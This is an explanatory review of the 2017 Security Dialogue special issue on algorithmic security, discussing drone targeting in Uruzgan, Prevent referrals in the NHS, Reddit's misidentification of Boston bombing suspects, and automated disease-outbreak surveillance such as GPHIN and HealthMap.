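# "Securing with Algorithms": Louise Amoore and Rita Raley's 2017 Special Issue of Security Dialogue

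## What is the special issue, and why was it put together?

"Securing with algorithms" is a special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue* (volume 48, number 1), which SAGE published in February 2017. It is about the use of algorithms, or step-by-step computing procedures, to find threats and act on them. It contains five research articles and an introduction by the two guest editors, the political geographer Louise Amoore and the literary and media scholar Rita Raley. Amoore and Raley (2017) use "algorithm" more broadly than a programmer would, to also mean the whole arrangement of people, data and machines around the procedure. Their introduction (pages 3–10) went online on 12 December 2016, some weeks after the articles.

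The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) edits *Security Dialogue*, which comes out every two months. According to PRIO's *About the journal*, reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names, and Oxford University Press has since taken over as publisher. PRIO's *Security Dialogue* page describes the journal's remit as scholarship from the arts, humanities and social sciences that revisits and criticises the concept of security. In a study of the journal's identity, Wanneau places it at the edge of its field because it is critical and cross-disciplinary. So a professor of English was a less surprising guest editor there than at most security journals.

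### Origins and contents

The idea came from Claudia Aradau, a security scholar at King's College London, whom Amoore and Raley thank for "first persuading us, in a Toronto café, to edit this special issue". PRIO's *Our special issues and guest editors* lists her as co-editor of two earlier special issues, on technologies of risk (April 2008) and security devices (August 2015). Some of the contributors first presented their articles at workshops at Durham University, where Amoore teaches.

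Amoore had been working on the subject for more than a decade. *The Politics of Possibility* (Amoore, 2013) examined how governments after 11 September 2001 came to act on events that were very unlikely but would be catastrophic, and traced their techniques back to risk consultants, computer science and commercial logistics. "Security and the incalculable" (Amoore, 2014), published in *Security Dialogue*, used arguments between Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein in the 1930s to examine the place of intuition in security calculations. Raley had written *Tactical Media*, a book on politically engaged media art, and had published on "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through the data they leave behind.

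The five articles are these:

- Lauren Wilcox, in *Embodying algorithmic war*, studies drone warfare through the massacre of 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010.
- Heath-Kelly, in *Algorithmic autoimmunity in the NHS* (2016), examines the training that teaches staff of Britain's National Health Service to spot patients at risk of radicalisation.
- Nick Lally reconstructs the amateur hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers on the discussion site Reddit in April 2013, in an article that he later reprinted in his dissertation, *Coded Governance* (2018).
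- Stephen Roberts and Stefan Elbe, in *Catching the flu* (2016), follow three internet-based systems that search for early signs of disease outbreaks.
- Silvia Mollicchi writes about military camouflage whose patterns come from algorithms.

### Critical security studies

The special issue covers subjects as different as a massacre, a staff training course, a message board, influenza and camouflage. They fit in one volume because of critical security studies, the research tradition that investigates how something comes to count as a threat, who makes it one, and with what effects.

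The tradition grew up in opposition to an older one. The textbook *Critical Security Studies* (Peoples and Vaughan Williams 2010) describes the older approach as the study of states and the wars between them, with both taken as permanent features of the world. In the early 1980s the theorist Robert Cox called work of that kind "problem-solving theory", which accepts the world as it stands and tries to manage the problems that arise within it. Critical theory, in Cox's sense, examines how those problems came to be the ones that matter, and who benefits from that choice. Applied to security, this means treating what should be protected as an open question. It could be the state, but it could also be a person whom the state endangers. Ken Booth, one of the tradition's founders, observed that for countless people their own state is the main threat.

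Booth and his colleagues in Aberystwyth wrote Critical Security Studies with capital letters and tied it to the goal of human emancipation. Amoore and Raley address their work to the lower-case version, a looser group of approaches that includes feminist, postcolonial and poststructuralist work.

One influential idea in that family is securitisation, the claim that people turn an issue into a security threat by speaking of it as one. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of the migrant camp at Calais. Calling it "the Jungle" presents it as lawless, which prepares an audience to accept extraordinary measures. The theory assumes a speaker and an audience. But a program can move a traveller's name to the top of a list, and so make them miss a flight, without anyone having to persuade the public. Much of the special issue is about cases like this, where suspicion forms without anyone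 having argued for it.

### From cybernetics to bulk data

Amoore and Raley begin their history of computers in security in the mid-twentieth century with cybernetics, the science of control and feedback in machines and living things. They use the historian Orit Halpern's definition of it as "a science of control or prediction of future events and actions". Statistics, probabilistic models and the analysis of behaviour entered international relations in the same period. Algorithms were attractive during the Cold War because they promised a clear procedure for making decisions, even when nobody knew what the other side would do.

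After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies wanted to "connect the dots" between records in separate databases. They turned to data mining, which searches large volumes of transactions for patterns. Many of the techniques came from business, and scholars had already traced how methods from advertising, insurance, finance and customer management moved into border control and counter-terrorism.

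In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were analysing communications data in bulk. Amoore and Raley point out that analysing so much data required algorithms, including pattern recognition and n-gram modelling, the statistical analysis of short sequences of words.

Aradau and Blanke (2015), in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, set out the official defence of these programmes. President Obama said that the NSA was collecting only metadata, such as the length of a call or where it came from, and that nobody was listening to the calls. An NSA director told a court that analysts only ever reviewed a very small percentage of what the agency collected. On this view, surveillance starts when a person looks at the data, and the machine processing before that is harmless. Computer scientists replied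 in a brief to the court that call records alone reveal a great deal of intimate information. Aradau and Blanke dispute the line between metadata and content, the sharp division between human and machine, and the claim that agencies must collect everything for algorithms to anticipate the next attack. Amoore and Raley also reject the division between human and machine.

In the history section of their introduction, Amoore and Raley deny that there has been an "epistemological break" with the past, but they later write that the historical significance of machine learning is impossible to overstate. Aradau and Blanke had warned against claims like the second, because security professionals use the supposed novelty of big data to justify urgent new measures. Amoore and Raley seem to mean that the alliance between computing and security is old but the way the software gets its criteria is new,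 which would make the two statements compatible.

### Rules and learning

An invented example illustrates the change. An official at a border post writes a rule to flag anyone who paid cash for a one-way ticket, and a computer checks each passenger against it. This is a rules-based algorithm, which applies criteria fixed in advance. Anyone with access to the system can read the rule, and an officer can explain it to the person stopped. A smuggler who hears about it can avoid being flagged by paying by card.

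In machine learning, a program derives its own criteria from data. Suppose the post now gives a program the records of 50,000 past passengers, 200 of whom officers caught smuggling, and has it find what best separates the 200 from the rest. The result may be a combination of booking hour, luggage weight and length of stopover, each with a numerical weight that nobody chose. When a new passenger scores high enough on this combination, their name appears on an officer's screen, quite possibly with no reason given. If engineers retrain the program on next month's arrests, the combination will change.

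Amoore and Raley call the first kind of reasoning deductive, since it moves from a rule to a case, and the second abductive, since it moves from observed patterns to a plausible hypothesis. They say a learning system starts without a fixed description of a threat and generates one as it goes. They mention watchlists that update in real time and "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack people based on patterns in data.

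The boundary between rules-based systems and machine learning is less clear in practice than in the border post example. The editors themselves say that the data mining of 2001 already looked for patterns first and produced rules afterwards. They also put statistical regression on the rules-based side, although computer scientists usually count it as machine learning, since a regression fits its weights to data just as the invented program does. And many trained models stay fixed until someone retrains them. The more dependable difference is legibility. An official can read a rule about cash and one-way tickets and object to it, but when a system has thousands or millions of learned weights, even the people who built it may struggle to say why one passenger scored higher than another. Amoore and Raley do not claim that rules have disappeared, and they class the scoring of news reports in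 Roberts and Elbe's disease surveillance systems as a rules-based technique.

### The gap the editors saw

By 2017 there was plenty of writing on drones, smart borders and predictive policing. In their introduction, Amoore and Raley complain that security scholars had debated algorithms partly in isolation from "feminist and posthuman analyses of science, technology and militarization". They use two authors to represent that literature.

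Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science, argued in a 1988 essay that all knowledge comes from some position, through some body and some instrument, and that believing in a view of everything hides the believer's own position. She wrote of "visualizing technologies without apparent limit", a phrase that fits a drone's video feed or an agency's bulk database. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traced how cybernetics encouraged people to imagine that information could exist without any material body, and argued that it cannot.

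The editors take the idea of embodiment from these two, meaning that algorithmic action always takes place through particular bodies and affects particular bodies. Drone strikes are the clearest example. Geographical Imaginations' *Tracking and targeting*, an essay on air war, points to the pilots, sensor operators and many others who carry out the operation, and to the people the missile hits, in contrast to the common picture of remote, bloodless, automated war. *Embodying algorithmic war* goes further, with Wilcox calling drone warfare "both embodied and embodying". By "embodying", she means that the system helps make bodies into what they then appear to be, for instance by sorting figures on a screen by gender and race.

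"Posthuman" here refers to a family of theories that treat thought and agency as spread across people and machines, and deny that they belong to a self-contained individual. It is the more misleading of the two terms, because it suggests robots that have replaced people. If software picks one name out of ten million and an analyst then finds the file alarming, it is hard to say which of them identified the suspect. Hayles adds that the independent, self-directing individual of liberal philosophy only ever described the fraction of humanity with the wealth and power to live that way. The word had no settled meaning in security research. Schwarz (2017) thought that any work on "posthuman security" would first have to define "posthuman", and noted that others used the phrase as a broad umbrella term.

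The gap was partly real. *Security Dialogue* had published a special issue on gender and security in December 2004, as PRIO records, so its readers already knew of feminist work. Geographical Imaginations also refers to a "cascade of essays" about embodiment and drones, including Wilcox's. The editors say more narrowly that little attention had gone to how algorithms act in embodied ways, and they soften their broader charge with "to a certain extent". Weiss Evans, Leese and Rychnovska (2020), in *Science, technology, security*, found that science and technology studies, the field to which Haraway's work is central, had in turn paid only low-level attention to security.

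Aradau and Blanke had used computer science to fill such a gap. They reasoned that the methods of the NSA and GCHQ, though secret, were unlikely to differ widely from the published state of the art, so a critic could use computer scientists' disputes to challenge the agencies' claims. Amoore and Raley drew on the humanities instead. They quote Hayles's remark that "algorithms embody reasoning" and conclude that one can study an algorithm as a way of perceiving and knowing, much as a critic studies a style of painting or a narrative point of view. A critic taking this approach asks what a screening program makes visible, what it simplifies or leaves out, and what kind of future it presents as requiring action now. The introduction therefore gives little technical detail. It names several families of algorithm but leaves the explanation of how they work to the individual articles.

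## How do the articles show people being marked as threats?

Three of the five articles deal with suspects: travellers on a road in Afghanistan, people who come into contact with the NHS, and spectators at the Boston Marathon. In each case people did most of the sorting, though software was also involved. This makes the three cases a hard test for a theory about algorithms, but it is also easier to see where the criteria for suspicion came from.

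### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone flown by a crew at an air force base in Nevada followed three vehicles through the night along dirt roads in Uruzgan. In *Eyes in the Sky*, the geographer Derek Gregory (2017) reconstructs what happened from the US Army's investigation file. The drone was supporting American special forces, who were running an operation around the village of Khod, 5 to 12 kilometres away. The people in the vehicles knew nothing about the operation. They were Hazaras, members of a Shia minority whom the Taliban had massacred in 1998, and they were travelling together for safety to jobs, schools, shops and medical appointments.

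The drone crew took nearly everything they saw as hostile. They described the passengers as "military-aged males", or as adolescents who would be just as dangerous with a weapon. They called three vehicles in a row a "convoy". When the travellers prayed at dawn, the crew commented "that's what they do", meaning the Taliban. At least two of the travellers had guns, which is common in Afghanistan. When the vehicles turned on to a track that led away from Khod, the crew called it tactical manoeuvring. A turn towards the soldiers would presumably have looked worse, so any route would probably have seemed suspicious.

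Acting on these reports, the special forces commander called in two helicopters, which attacked with missiles and rockets. The drone did not fire. As the smoke cleared, its crew slowly realised that women and children were beside the wrecks. Everyone in the group was a civilian. Wilcox counts 23 dead. The Army's investigators thought an exact count impossible, and Gregory gives a range of 16 to 23, with 12 injured.

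The military blamed human error. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, punished six officers. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes the investigating general's finding that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force. If human error was the cause, a more professional crew would have got it right with the same equipment and categories, and the method of targeting would not need to change.

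In *Embodying algorithmic war*, Wilcox argues that drone warfare "reproduces gendered and racialized bodies" and that these make massacre possible, because the labels viewers give to figures on a screen determine how others may treat them. According to Geographical Imaginations, she distinguishes three ways in which drone warfare produces such bodies: visual, algorithmic and affective (through feeling). In Uruzgan, these would roughly correspond to the video picture, the sorting of figures into types, and the crew's readiness to find an enemy.

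The category "military-aged male" works much like the border official's rule about cash and one-way tickets. It uses two inputs, sex and approximate age, to mark someone as a possible fighter. Gender, Wilcox writes, "is put into the service of the violence it enables". Her wider target is the belief that an algorithm can be perfected until it removes identity and prejudice from security decisions. If sex is one of the criteria, a faster computer or a sharper camera will only apply that criterion more efficiently.

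Holder's later report, *Compliance Trap* (2022), examines how those involved made a strike that they already wanted count as lawful, both at the time and in the investigations afterwards. Their methods included identifying weapons and military-aged males. On this reading, the label was both a mistake about what was on the screen and a justification that the rules required.

A second group of viewers provides the best evidence both for Wilcox's view of how people see and against making too much of the technology. Officers at a special forces operations centre in Kandahar had the same video feed but did not read the vehicles as hostile. They planned to have helicopters force the vehicles to stop so that soldiers could question the passengers. So what the viewers brought to the pictures, rather than the pictures themselves, settled the matter. But both groups belonged to the same military and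 were watching through the same drone. The Nevada crew differed in their own judgement and their position in the chain of reports. The commander at Khod had gone into the field without the laptop that would have shown him the feed, so he had only the crew's descriptions. He later told investigators that the crew had not reported that young children were present, and that he would have asked for a stop if he had known.

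Gregory points out that critics, including Wilcox, have mostly worked from a transcript of the radio traffic because the video is still classified. A transcript is good evidence of how people talked themselves into a strike, but poor evidence of what they could have seen. A single strike, famous because it went so badly, also can't show how often drone crews make such judgements or how often someone overrules them. Christiane Wilke's study of a 2009 air strike at Kunduz, which Geographical Imaginations summarises, at least provides a second case. She found that NATO officers' assumptions about Afghanistan and about the gender of a civilian shaped whom they classed as civilians.

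Gregory also has a reservation about the word "embodying", arguing that targeting removes bodies as much as it makes them, because it turns a person into a moving point or a stream of data. *Digitising the virtual* (2020), which returns to the Uruzgan transcripts, similarly argues that the drone system reduces movement to a change of position, so a family's detour looks the same as an enemy's manoeuvre. The suspicion continued after the strike, when soldiers searched the dead for weapons and questioned the injured. An explosives specialist complained that someone had "contaminated" the scene by lining up the bodies and covering them. Gregory notes that nobody seems to have considered that villagers had come to help.

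Mike Hill disagrees with Wilcox more fundamentally, arguing in *On Posthuman War* (2022) that computation has moved beyond categories such as race and gender. Brandimarte (2023), in *Book Review*, explains this through Hill's example of the US census. As the census adds ethnic categories, the possible combinations multiply until identity becomes fluid, and a state that views identity this way can treat any citizen as a potential target. Hill argues that war now works on measurable properties such as terrain and brain activity, and that the old labels matter less. Brandimarte doubts this, because slave traders reduced people to numbers in an inventory long before there were computers. In Brandimarte's view, calculation and racial violence therefore have a shared history, and Hill too easily assumes that both the human being and computation were once neutral.

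The Uruzgan case partly supports Wilcox. The crew used one of the oldest military categories, the man of fighting age, and nothing in the record suggests that computation had dissolved it. But people were doing the classifying, and Hill is writing about data-driven systems. We would need to know what such a system uses to pick its targets before deciding between Wilcox and Hill.

### Prevent in the NHS

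The category of the military-aged male existed before the drone took off. In British hospitals, by contrast, Heath-Kelly argues that "fixed profiles no longer guide surveillance" and that surveillance itself produces the profile of the terrorist.

Prevent, the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, began after the London bombings of 2005. According to Heath-Kelly (2017), in *The geography of pre-criminal space*, the Labour government funded 70 local authorities in 2007 based on the number of Muslims living there. An area qualified if Muslims made up 5% of its population, a threshold that officials later cut to 2%. She compares the scheme to public health, where primary prevention protects everyone, as sewers do, secondary prevention concentrates on groups likely to fall ill, and tertiary prevention treats those who are already ill. Early Prevent was mostly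 secondary, with Muslim neighbourhoods treated as the groups at risk.

The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act of 2015 expanded the search for people at risk of radicalisation. Its "Prevent duty" requires schools, universities, prisons, health providers and other public bodies in England, Wales and Scotland to have "due regard" to the need to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. Hospitals train staff to notice and report signs of radicalisation. A safeguarding team, which normally protects vulnerable patients from abuse, screens the reports and passes some of them to the police. The NHS had no special knowledge of terrorism, but Heath-Kelly thinks the government chose it because it had about a million contacts with patients every 36 hours.

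She sees the logic of big data in this. Police gather as much information as possible about everybody and expect the pattern to emerge, whereas in an older style of policing they picked a suspect group and watched it. She calls the new method inductive because it moves from many observations to a general picture.

Heath-Kelly argues that British security policy has developed what she calls "autoimmunity". In an autoimmune disease, the immune system fails to distinguish the body's own tissue from an invader and attacks it. Similarly, she argues, the distinction between suspicious and non-suspicious bodies has collapsed, and the state now watches the whole population it means to protect. The official idea of vulnerability makes this collapse hard to reverse. As she reads the policy, anyone who adopts extreme views must have been vulnerable beforehand, or they would not have adopted them. This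 reasoning gives no way to rule anyone out, so everybody is potentially at risk.

The comparison with algorithms is looser than the article's title suggests. Heath-Kelly grants that Prevent "does not utilise algorithms as such", and says that big-data thinking influenced planners. A learning program also needs known outcomes to learn from, such as the 200 known smugglers at the invented border post. For reports from hospital wards to produce a profile in the same way, someone would have to find out which patients really were dangerous, work out what they had in common and send the result back to the staff. This is hard to do for terrorism. Heath-Kelly cites the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who argued that there are too few cases to yield the base rate that a statistical model needs.

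The rarity of planned violence also undermines the official belief that a bigger sample is better. Suppose 10 people in a million are planning violence, and staff spot 9 of them while wrongly suspecting only one in every thousand of the rest, which is probably far more accurate than real staff would be. They would report about 1,009 people, of whom about 1,000 would be harmless.

A later pilot study by Heath-Kelly and a colleague shows what staff relied on in practice. The twelve-month study covered NHS bodies in the English Midlands. The researchers interviewed safeguarding experts in six of them, analysed the training and collected 329 replies to an online questionnaire.

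The training lasted one or two hours. A trainer, who needed no expertise in terrorism, read from a Home Office script and played clips from a DVD. To win the audience's trust, the script had trainers confess that they too had once found it hard to accept Prevent as a form of safeguarding. It steered discussion towards emotional states, such as low self-esteem, family upheaval and social exclusion, and gave no list of behaviours to report. So far this fits the claim that no fixed profile guides the staff. One pair of interviewees described a safeguarding professional's skill as a "gut instinct that there's something, but I don't know what".

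The questionnaire results fit this account less well. Of those who replied, 74% said they would raise a Prevent query about someone who watched beheading videos. About 70% said they were likely to refer someone for possessing radical philosophy, and 82% for hate speech against minorities. None of these signs came from the training. The researchers concluded that staff had picked them up from the media and popular culture, which means that staff did have a fairly stable profile in mind. Department of Health guidance from 2011 had also provided an official profile of sorts, listing the experience of migration and distance from one's cultural and religious heritage among the things that could make a person vulnerable.

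Other answers suggest how unsure the staff were. Although 71% gave the training at least seven out of ten for explaining the signs of radicalisation, only about a third felt at all confident that they could tell radicalisation from an interest in Middle Eastern politics. Only 47% agreed that Prevent was simply safeguarding. A general practitioner said that ordinary safeguarding protects the patient, but with Prevent "you're protecting the state from that person".

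These figures are rough. Three-quarters of the replies came from a single mental health trust, in an area that was not a government priority for Prevent, and some of the other respondents heard of the survey through a Muslim advocacy network. The questions were also hypothetical, and what people say they would report may differ a good deal from what they do report. Still, the survey helps separate where the state looks from whom staff pick out, two things that the word "inductive" runs together. Heath-Kelly argues convincingly that the state had stopped choosing in advance where to look, but the distinction between suspicious and non-suspicious bodies had collapsed much less in practice than on paper. In her companion article, she says that Muslims and people of colour still made up most of the referrals to the police, because teachers and health workers absorb the same hostile media images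 as everyone else.

### The Boston bombers and Reddit

Boston had an actual sorting program, and Lally could describe how it worked. Two bombs went off near the finish line of the marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 250. The FBI asked the public for photographs and video. Users of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums, set up one called /r/findbostonbombers and began their own analysis of the pictures. They tracked people from one photograph to the next, marked who was watching the race and who was not, and drew diagrams showing whether a pressure-cooker bomb would fit into a particular bag.

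The forum's users accused the wrong people. Their top suspects were two men of colour with bags, a high-school runner and his coach, whom the *New York Post* put on its front page on 18 April under the words "BAG MEN". After the FBI released pictures of its real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, rumours spread that one of the men pictured was Sunil Tripathi, a missing student. Searchers later found Tripathi's body in a river. The users could not have found the bombers in the images from the original amateur investigation, because none of them showed the Tsarnaevs.

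Lally attributes this failure to the interaction between the site's culture and its software. Users can vote each post up or down, which adds or subtracts a point. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top, but they sink as they age. The site ranks comments in a similar way without penalizing them for age, and the default order includes a statistical correction so that early comments do not stay on top just because they came first.

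This can keep most users from seeing a warning. In an invented example, a user posts a photograph of a man with a rucksack, and 300 people vote it up and 100 vote it down, for a score of 200. Another user posts a warning that the man is probably innocent, which gets 210 votes up and 190 down, for a score of 20. More than half of those who voted on the warning agreed with it, but if the first page holds 25 posts and 25 others score above 20, the warning is no longer on that page. Then 400 more people arrive and vote in the same proportions as before. All of them see the accusation, and its score rises to 400. Only 40 of them reach the warning, and its score rises to 22. The gap between the two scores has grown from 180 points to 378, although nobody has changed their mind.

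Lally quotes a Reddit user who predicted that the few people arguing for restraint "will be heavily downvoted". He also draws on Adrienne Massanari's ethnography of the site, which describes a herding effect. He cites the journalist James Surowiecki's argument that crowds judge well only when their members think independently, which Reddit users don't do when they can see how everyone else has voted.

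Lally's evidence for the effect in this forum is weaker. He read seven threads containing 1,344 comments, posted between 17 and 19 April and preserved by the Internet Archive. He chose threads in which people discussed the investigation and its methods, so doubters may be over-represented. He also read the comments visible in the default view, so Reddit's sorting helped select his sample. A study of which comments voting pushed down would need to include those comments. Some warnings remained visible, since he quotes a user who called the whole forum "a witch hunt". His material shows very well how people argued about what they were doing, but measuring the effect of voting would require comparing the same discussion sorted by votes and sorted by time.

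Prejudice also influenced whom people suspected. An image posted on 4chan, another message board, listed four reasons for suspecting a man: he was alone, he was "brown", he had a black backpack and he was not watching the race. Lally found no other criteria as openly racist as these, and the Reddit forum's rules forbade racism. He still compares the amateur detectives to drone crews, who come to see civilians as "military-aged males". Both groups searched fragmentary pictures for someone who matched an idea they already had.

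The voting also doesn't explain how the accusations reached millions of people who had never visited the forum. Tapia, LaLone and Kim (2014), who analysed tweets sent during the crisis, describe the national media following the online investigations and reporting the results as fact. Many of the forum's defenders blamed the press for this, and pointed to a rule against spreading images beyond the site. Another user thought it naive to have expected a public forum to stay private. Mcintyre (2015), in *Relational Agency, Networked Technology, and the Social Media Aftermath*, concludes from the same forum that responsibility has to be spread across the whole network, including the machines. That is a fair account of what happened, but it is little help to the Tripathi family. The forum's moderator did at least apologise to them.

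Nhan, Huey and Broll (2015) take a more hopeful view of the same events in *Digilantism*. They also analysed posts by Reddit users, and found people sharing information and in some cases applying expertise to the clues. They accept that the users neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help, but they see a potential role for the public in security. Lally's material gives this view some support. In one thread that did not discuss suspects, a user who claimed to work in video analysis combined several films and photographs to work out the exact positions of the two bombs, and others praised the result.

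That thread had the same software and many of the same people as the ones that went wrong, but it dealt with a different question. Overlapping photographs can show where a bomb went off, but not who looks guilty. One user recognized this at the time. When someone mentioned the Vancouver riots, where the public had helped to identify offenders from pictures, the user replied that those pictures showed people already known to have committed crimes, and that nobody had asked the public to guess from photographs taken before the riot who might join in.

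## What do the articles say about detecting outbreaks and hiding from view?

Disease surveillance is easier to judge than the search for suspects. When a computer system reports a possible outbreak, somebody can usually test for the virus, so there is a record of the warnings and what followed. A hospital that reports a patient to Prevent may never learn whether the patient was dangerous.

Roberts and Elbe write about syndromic surveillance, the practice of watching indirect signs of illness, such as news reports, before diagnoses arrive. In the older system, doctors and laboratories reported cases to their government, which then informed the World Health Organization (WHO). This was slow, and Mawudeku and Blench point out in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* (2005) that some governments kept quiet to protect trade and tourism. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's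 *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021), the international rules of 1969 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could act only on what governments officially told it.

The article's other main term is algorithmic governmentality. "Governmentality" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the reasoning and techniques that authorities use to manage a population. Algorithmic governmentality means governing through patterns that software finds in data. *Big Data, Algorithmic Governmentality and the Regulation of Pandemic Risk* (2019) contrasts it with how states have counted the sick and the dead since the late eighteenth century to decide on measures such as quarantine. The newer systems search material that people wrote for other reasons and look for the odd item that might be the start of an epidemic.

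### From a mailing list to an automatic map

*Catching the flu* follows three systems in the order they appeared and finds that each relied more on algorithms than the one before.

The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, or ProMED-mail, began in the early 1990s as an email list. *Global Infectious Disease Surveillance and Detection* describes it as free, with more than 37,000 subscribers in over 150 countries. Volunteers search the world's media for reports of disease, which moderators and experts review before sending them out. The Canadian review panel noted in 2021 that ProMED still did this without algorithms. One of its first successes was reporting an outbreak of Ebola at Kikwit, in Zaire, in 1995.

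The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is a Canadian government system that started as a prototype in 1997, in partnership with WHO. The idea dates from 1994, when television stations around the world reported plague in the Indian city of Surat. GPHIN's software collects news articles every 15 minutes, mostly from commercial news databases, then sorts and translates them and scores their relevance. A small team of multilingual analysts reads many of the articles and decides which events deserve a warning.

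HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, puts outbreaks on a public map. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, explain that its software gathers reports every hour and identifies the disease and location from the text of each one. It then labels each report as breaking news, a warning, a follow-up, background or unrelated to disease, and shows only the breaking news. In its first year or so, HealthMap processed about 134 alerts a day, roughly half of them breaking news.

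HealthMap, the most automated of the three systems, still relies on people. Keller and colleagues, who built these systems, call it fully automated, but they also mention that a person looks through all its alerts every day. HealthMap also gets some of its information from the volunteers of ProMED, the least automated system.

### How GPHIN scores an article

Amoore and Raley use the relevance score as their example of a rules-based technique, and GPHIN's staff have described how it worked. In Mawudeku and Blench's account, the software first assigned an article to one or more categories, such as human diseases, animal diseases or chemical incidents. Each category had a list of keywords, and each keyword had a value. A formula turned the values of the keywords in the article into a score, which decided what happened next:

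- Above a certain threshold, the software published the article in GPHIN's database.
- Above a second, higher threshold, it also emailed the article to subscribers as an alert.
- Below a low threshold, it put the article in the trash.
- Anything between the trash and publication thresholds went to an analyst, who could publish it, send it out as an alert or discard it.

The formula was proprietary, and Mawudeku and Blench give no figures for the thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the software adds up the values, with "outbreak" worth 30 points, "pneumonia" 25, "antiviral" 20, "illness" 15 and "hospital" 10. It trashes anything below 25 and publishes anything above 60. A report of an outbreak of pneumonia at a hospital scores 65, and the software publishes it without anyone reading it. A business story about a company selling more antiviral drugs because of an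 illness in southern China scores 35 and goes to an analyst. If the story hadn't mentioned the illness, it would have scored 20 and gone in the trash.

A report like the second story did appear in January 2003. It was a financial item about rising sales of antivirals in Guangdong, and it was the first English-language report of the outbreak later known as SARS. Such an item may well score low on a keyword list, but an analyst following Guangdong would see at once why it matters. GPHIN's analysts also checked the trash for articles that the software had wrongly thrown out.

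The lower threshold partly determines how much the staff have to read, so setting it is a decision about their workload as well as about disease. By 2021 the software collected about 7,000 articles a day and passed about 3,500 to analysts for review. Between 1,000 and 1,500 of those went into the database.

By 2008, analysts rather than the software chose which articles to send out as alerts, and a very high score was no longer enough (Blench 2008, *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*). By 2020 an alert required a discussion among the analysts on shift, advice from a senior epidemiologist and a director's approval.

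*Global Public Health Surveillance using Media Reports* (Carter, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a redesigned GPHIN that went live in 2017, the year of the special issue. Its relevance scores came from a program that had learned from about 1,400 documents which words and parts of words distinguish a first report of an outbreak from an opinion piece or an article about "Bieber fever". The editors' example of a rules-based system therefore became a case of machine learning almost as soon as they had published it. The scores were still used in much the same way, with articles in the middle range going to analysts.

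The redesign also added a feature closer to what Amoore and Raley mean by a system that generates its own threats. Every day the software searches for statistically unusual pairings of a keyword and a place, and lists them as new "narratives". It produces 20 to 50 of these from as many as 10,000 articles, and nobody has to specify which disease to look for. It is unclear whether this helps. An official report on the project, which the Canadian panel quotes, found the newest features hard to evaluate because there was no baseline.

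### The record of early warnings

GPHIN's best-known success is detecting SARS. It picked up reports of an unusual outbreak in Guangdong on 27 November 2002, but WHO did not inform the public until February 2003. The reports were in Chinese, which the prototype could not yet display to users, so analysts translated the headlines themselves and emailed them out with the original articles. Brownstein, Freifeld and colleagues add in *Surveillance Sans Frontières* that people on ProMED were also discussing an outbreak in Guangzhou well before the official reports. Software seems to have had little to do with either warning, since Blench notes that GPHIN's staff were still monitoring Chinese-language sources by hand.

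Automation deserves more of the credit for detecting Ebola. On 14 March 2014, HealthMap's text-processing software identified a media report of a "strange fever" in Macenta, Guinea, eight days before the health ministry confirmed Ebola. The software still relied on a journalist who had already reported the fever. Such software finds local knowledge faster than officials would pass it on, but it can't find an outbreak that nobody has written about.

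Keller and colleagues report a broader assessment by WHO, which had helped to set up GPHIN. Of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001, GPHIN was the first to detect 56%. This is impressive for a prototype that processed only English and French, but the figure doesn't account for false alarms or outbreaks that both GPHIN and WHO missed. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) wrote that nobody had yet systematically evaluated how well such systems detect outbreaks worldwide. They set out to do so by comparing reports with seasonal flu epidemics in 24 countries.

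Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to track flu through searches rather than news reports. It compared 50 million common search terms with past flu figures and used the ones that rose and fell with the disease to estimate current cases. At first this gave results well ahead of the official statistics, and *Big Data, Algorithmic Governmentality and the Regulation of Pandemic Risk* treats it as a turning point for disease surveillance. But in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about double the official ones, and Google closed it in August 2015. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, argues that the search data had become detached from the illness it was supposed to track. This could happen because people also search for flu after seeing news about it. A GPHIN analyst who doubts a score can read the article behind it, but Flu Trends drew each estimate from millions of searches, with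 no comparable text to check.

GPHIN's first signal of COVID-19 came at 10:30 pm on 30 December 2019, when the analyst on duty found an article in the *South China Morning Post* about an outbreak of pneumonia. It was in the next morning's report to Canadian officials, and the heads of the public health agency were acting on it by 1 January. ProMED and BlueDot, another early-warning system, noticed the outbreak on the same day as GPHIN. Since ProMED did not use algorithms, it is hard to argue that algorithms were decisive. GPHIN's analysts later searched the previous months' data for signs they had missed and found none.

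### Has the role of knowledge changed?

Roberts and Elbe conclude that the turn to algorithms "marks a significant shift in the underlying problem, nature and role of knowledge" in security policy. The evidence for the three parts of this claim varies.

*Big Data, Algorithmic Governmentality and the Regulation of Pandemic Risk* argues at length that the problem has changed from too little information to too much, and GPHIN's workload supports this. In KMWorld's *Mining content for early threat detection*, Mawudeku, who ran the network, says that the swine flu pandemic of 2009 pushed the number of articles from 4,000 a day to more than 20,000, and that nobody could track so many without technology. GPHIN later handled more news with fewer staff, going from the equivalent of about 15 full-time employees in 2009–10 to about 12 in 2020–21. But news can still be entirely missing from the one city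 that matters. The analysts who looked back through late 2019 had an enormous archive, and it contained nothing useful about the new disease.

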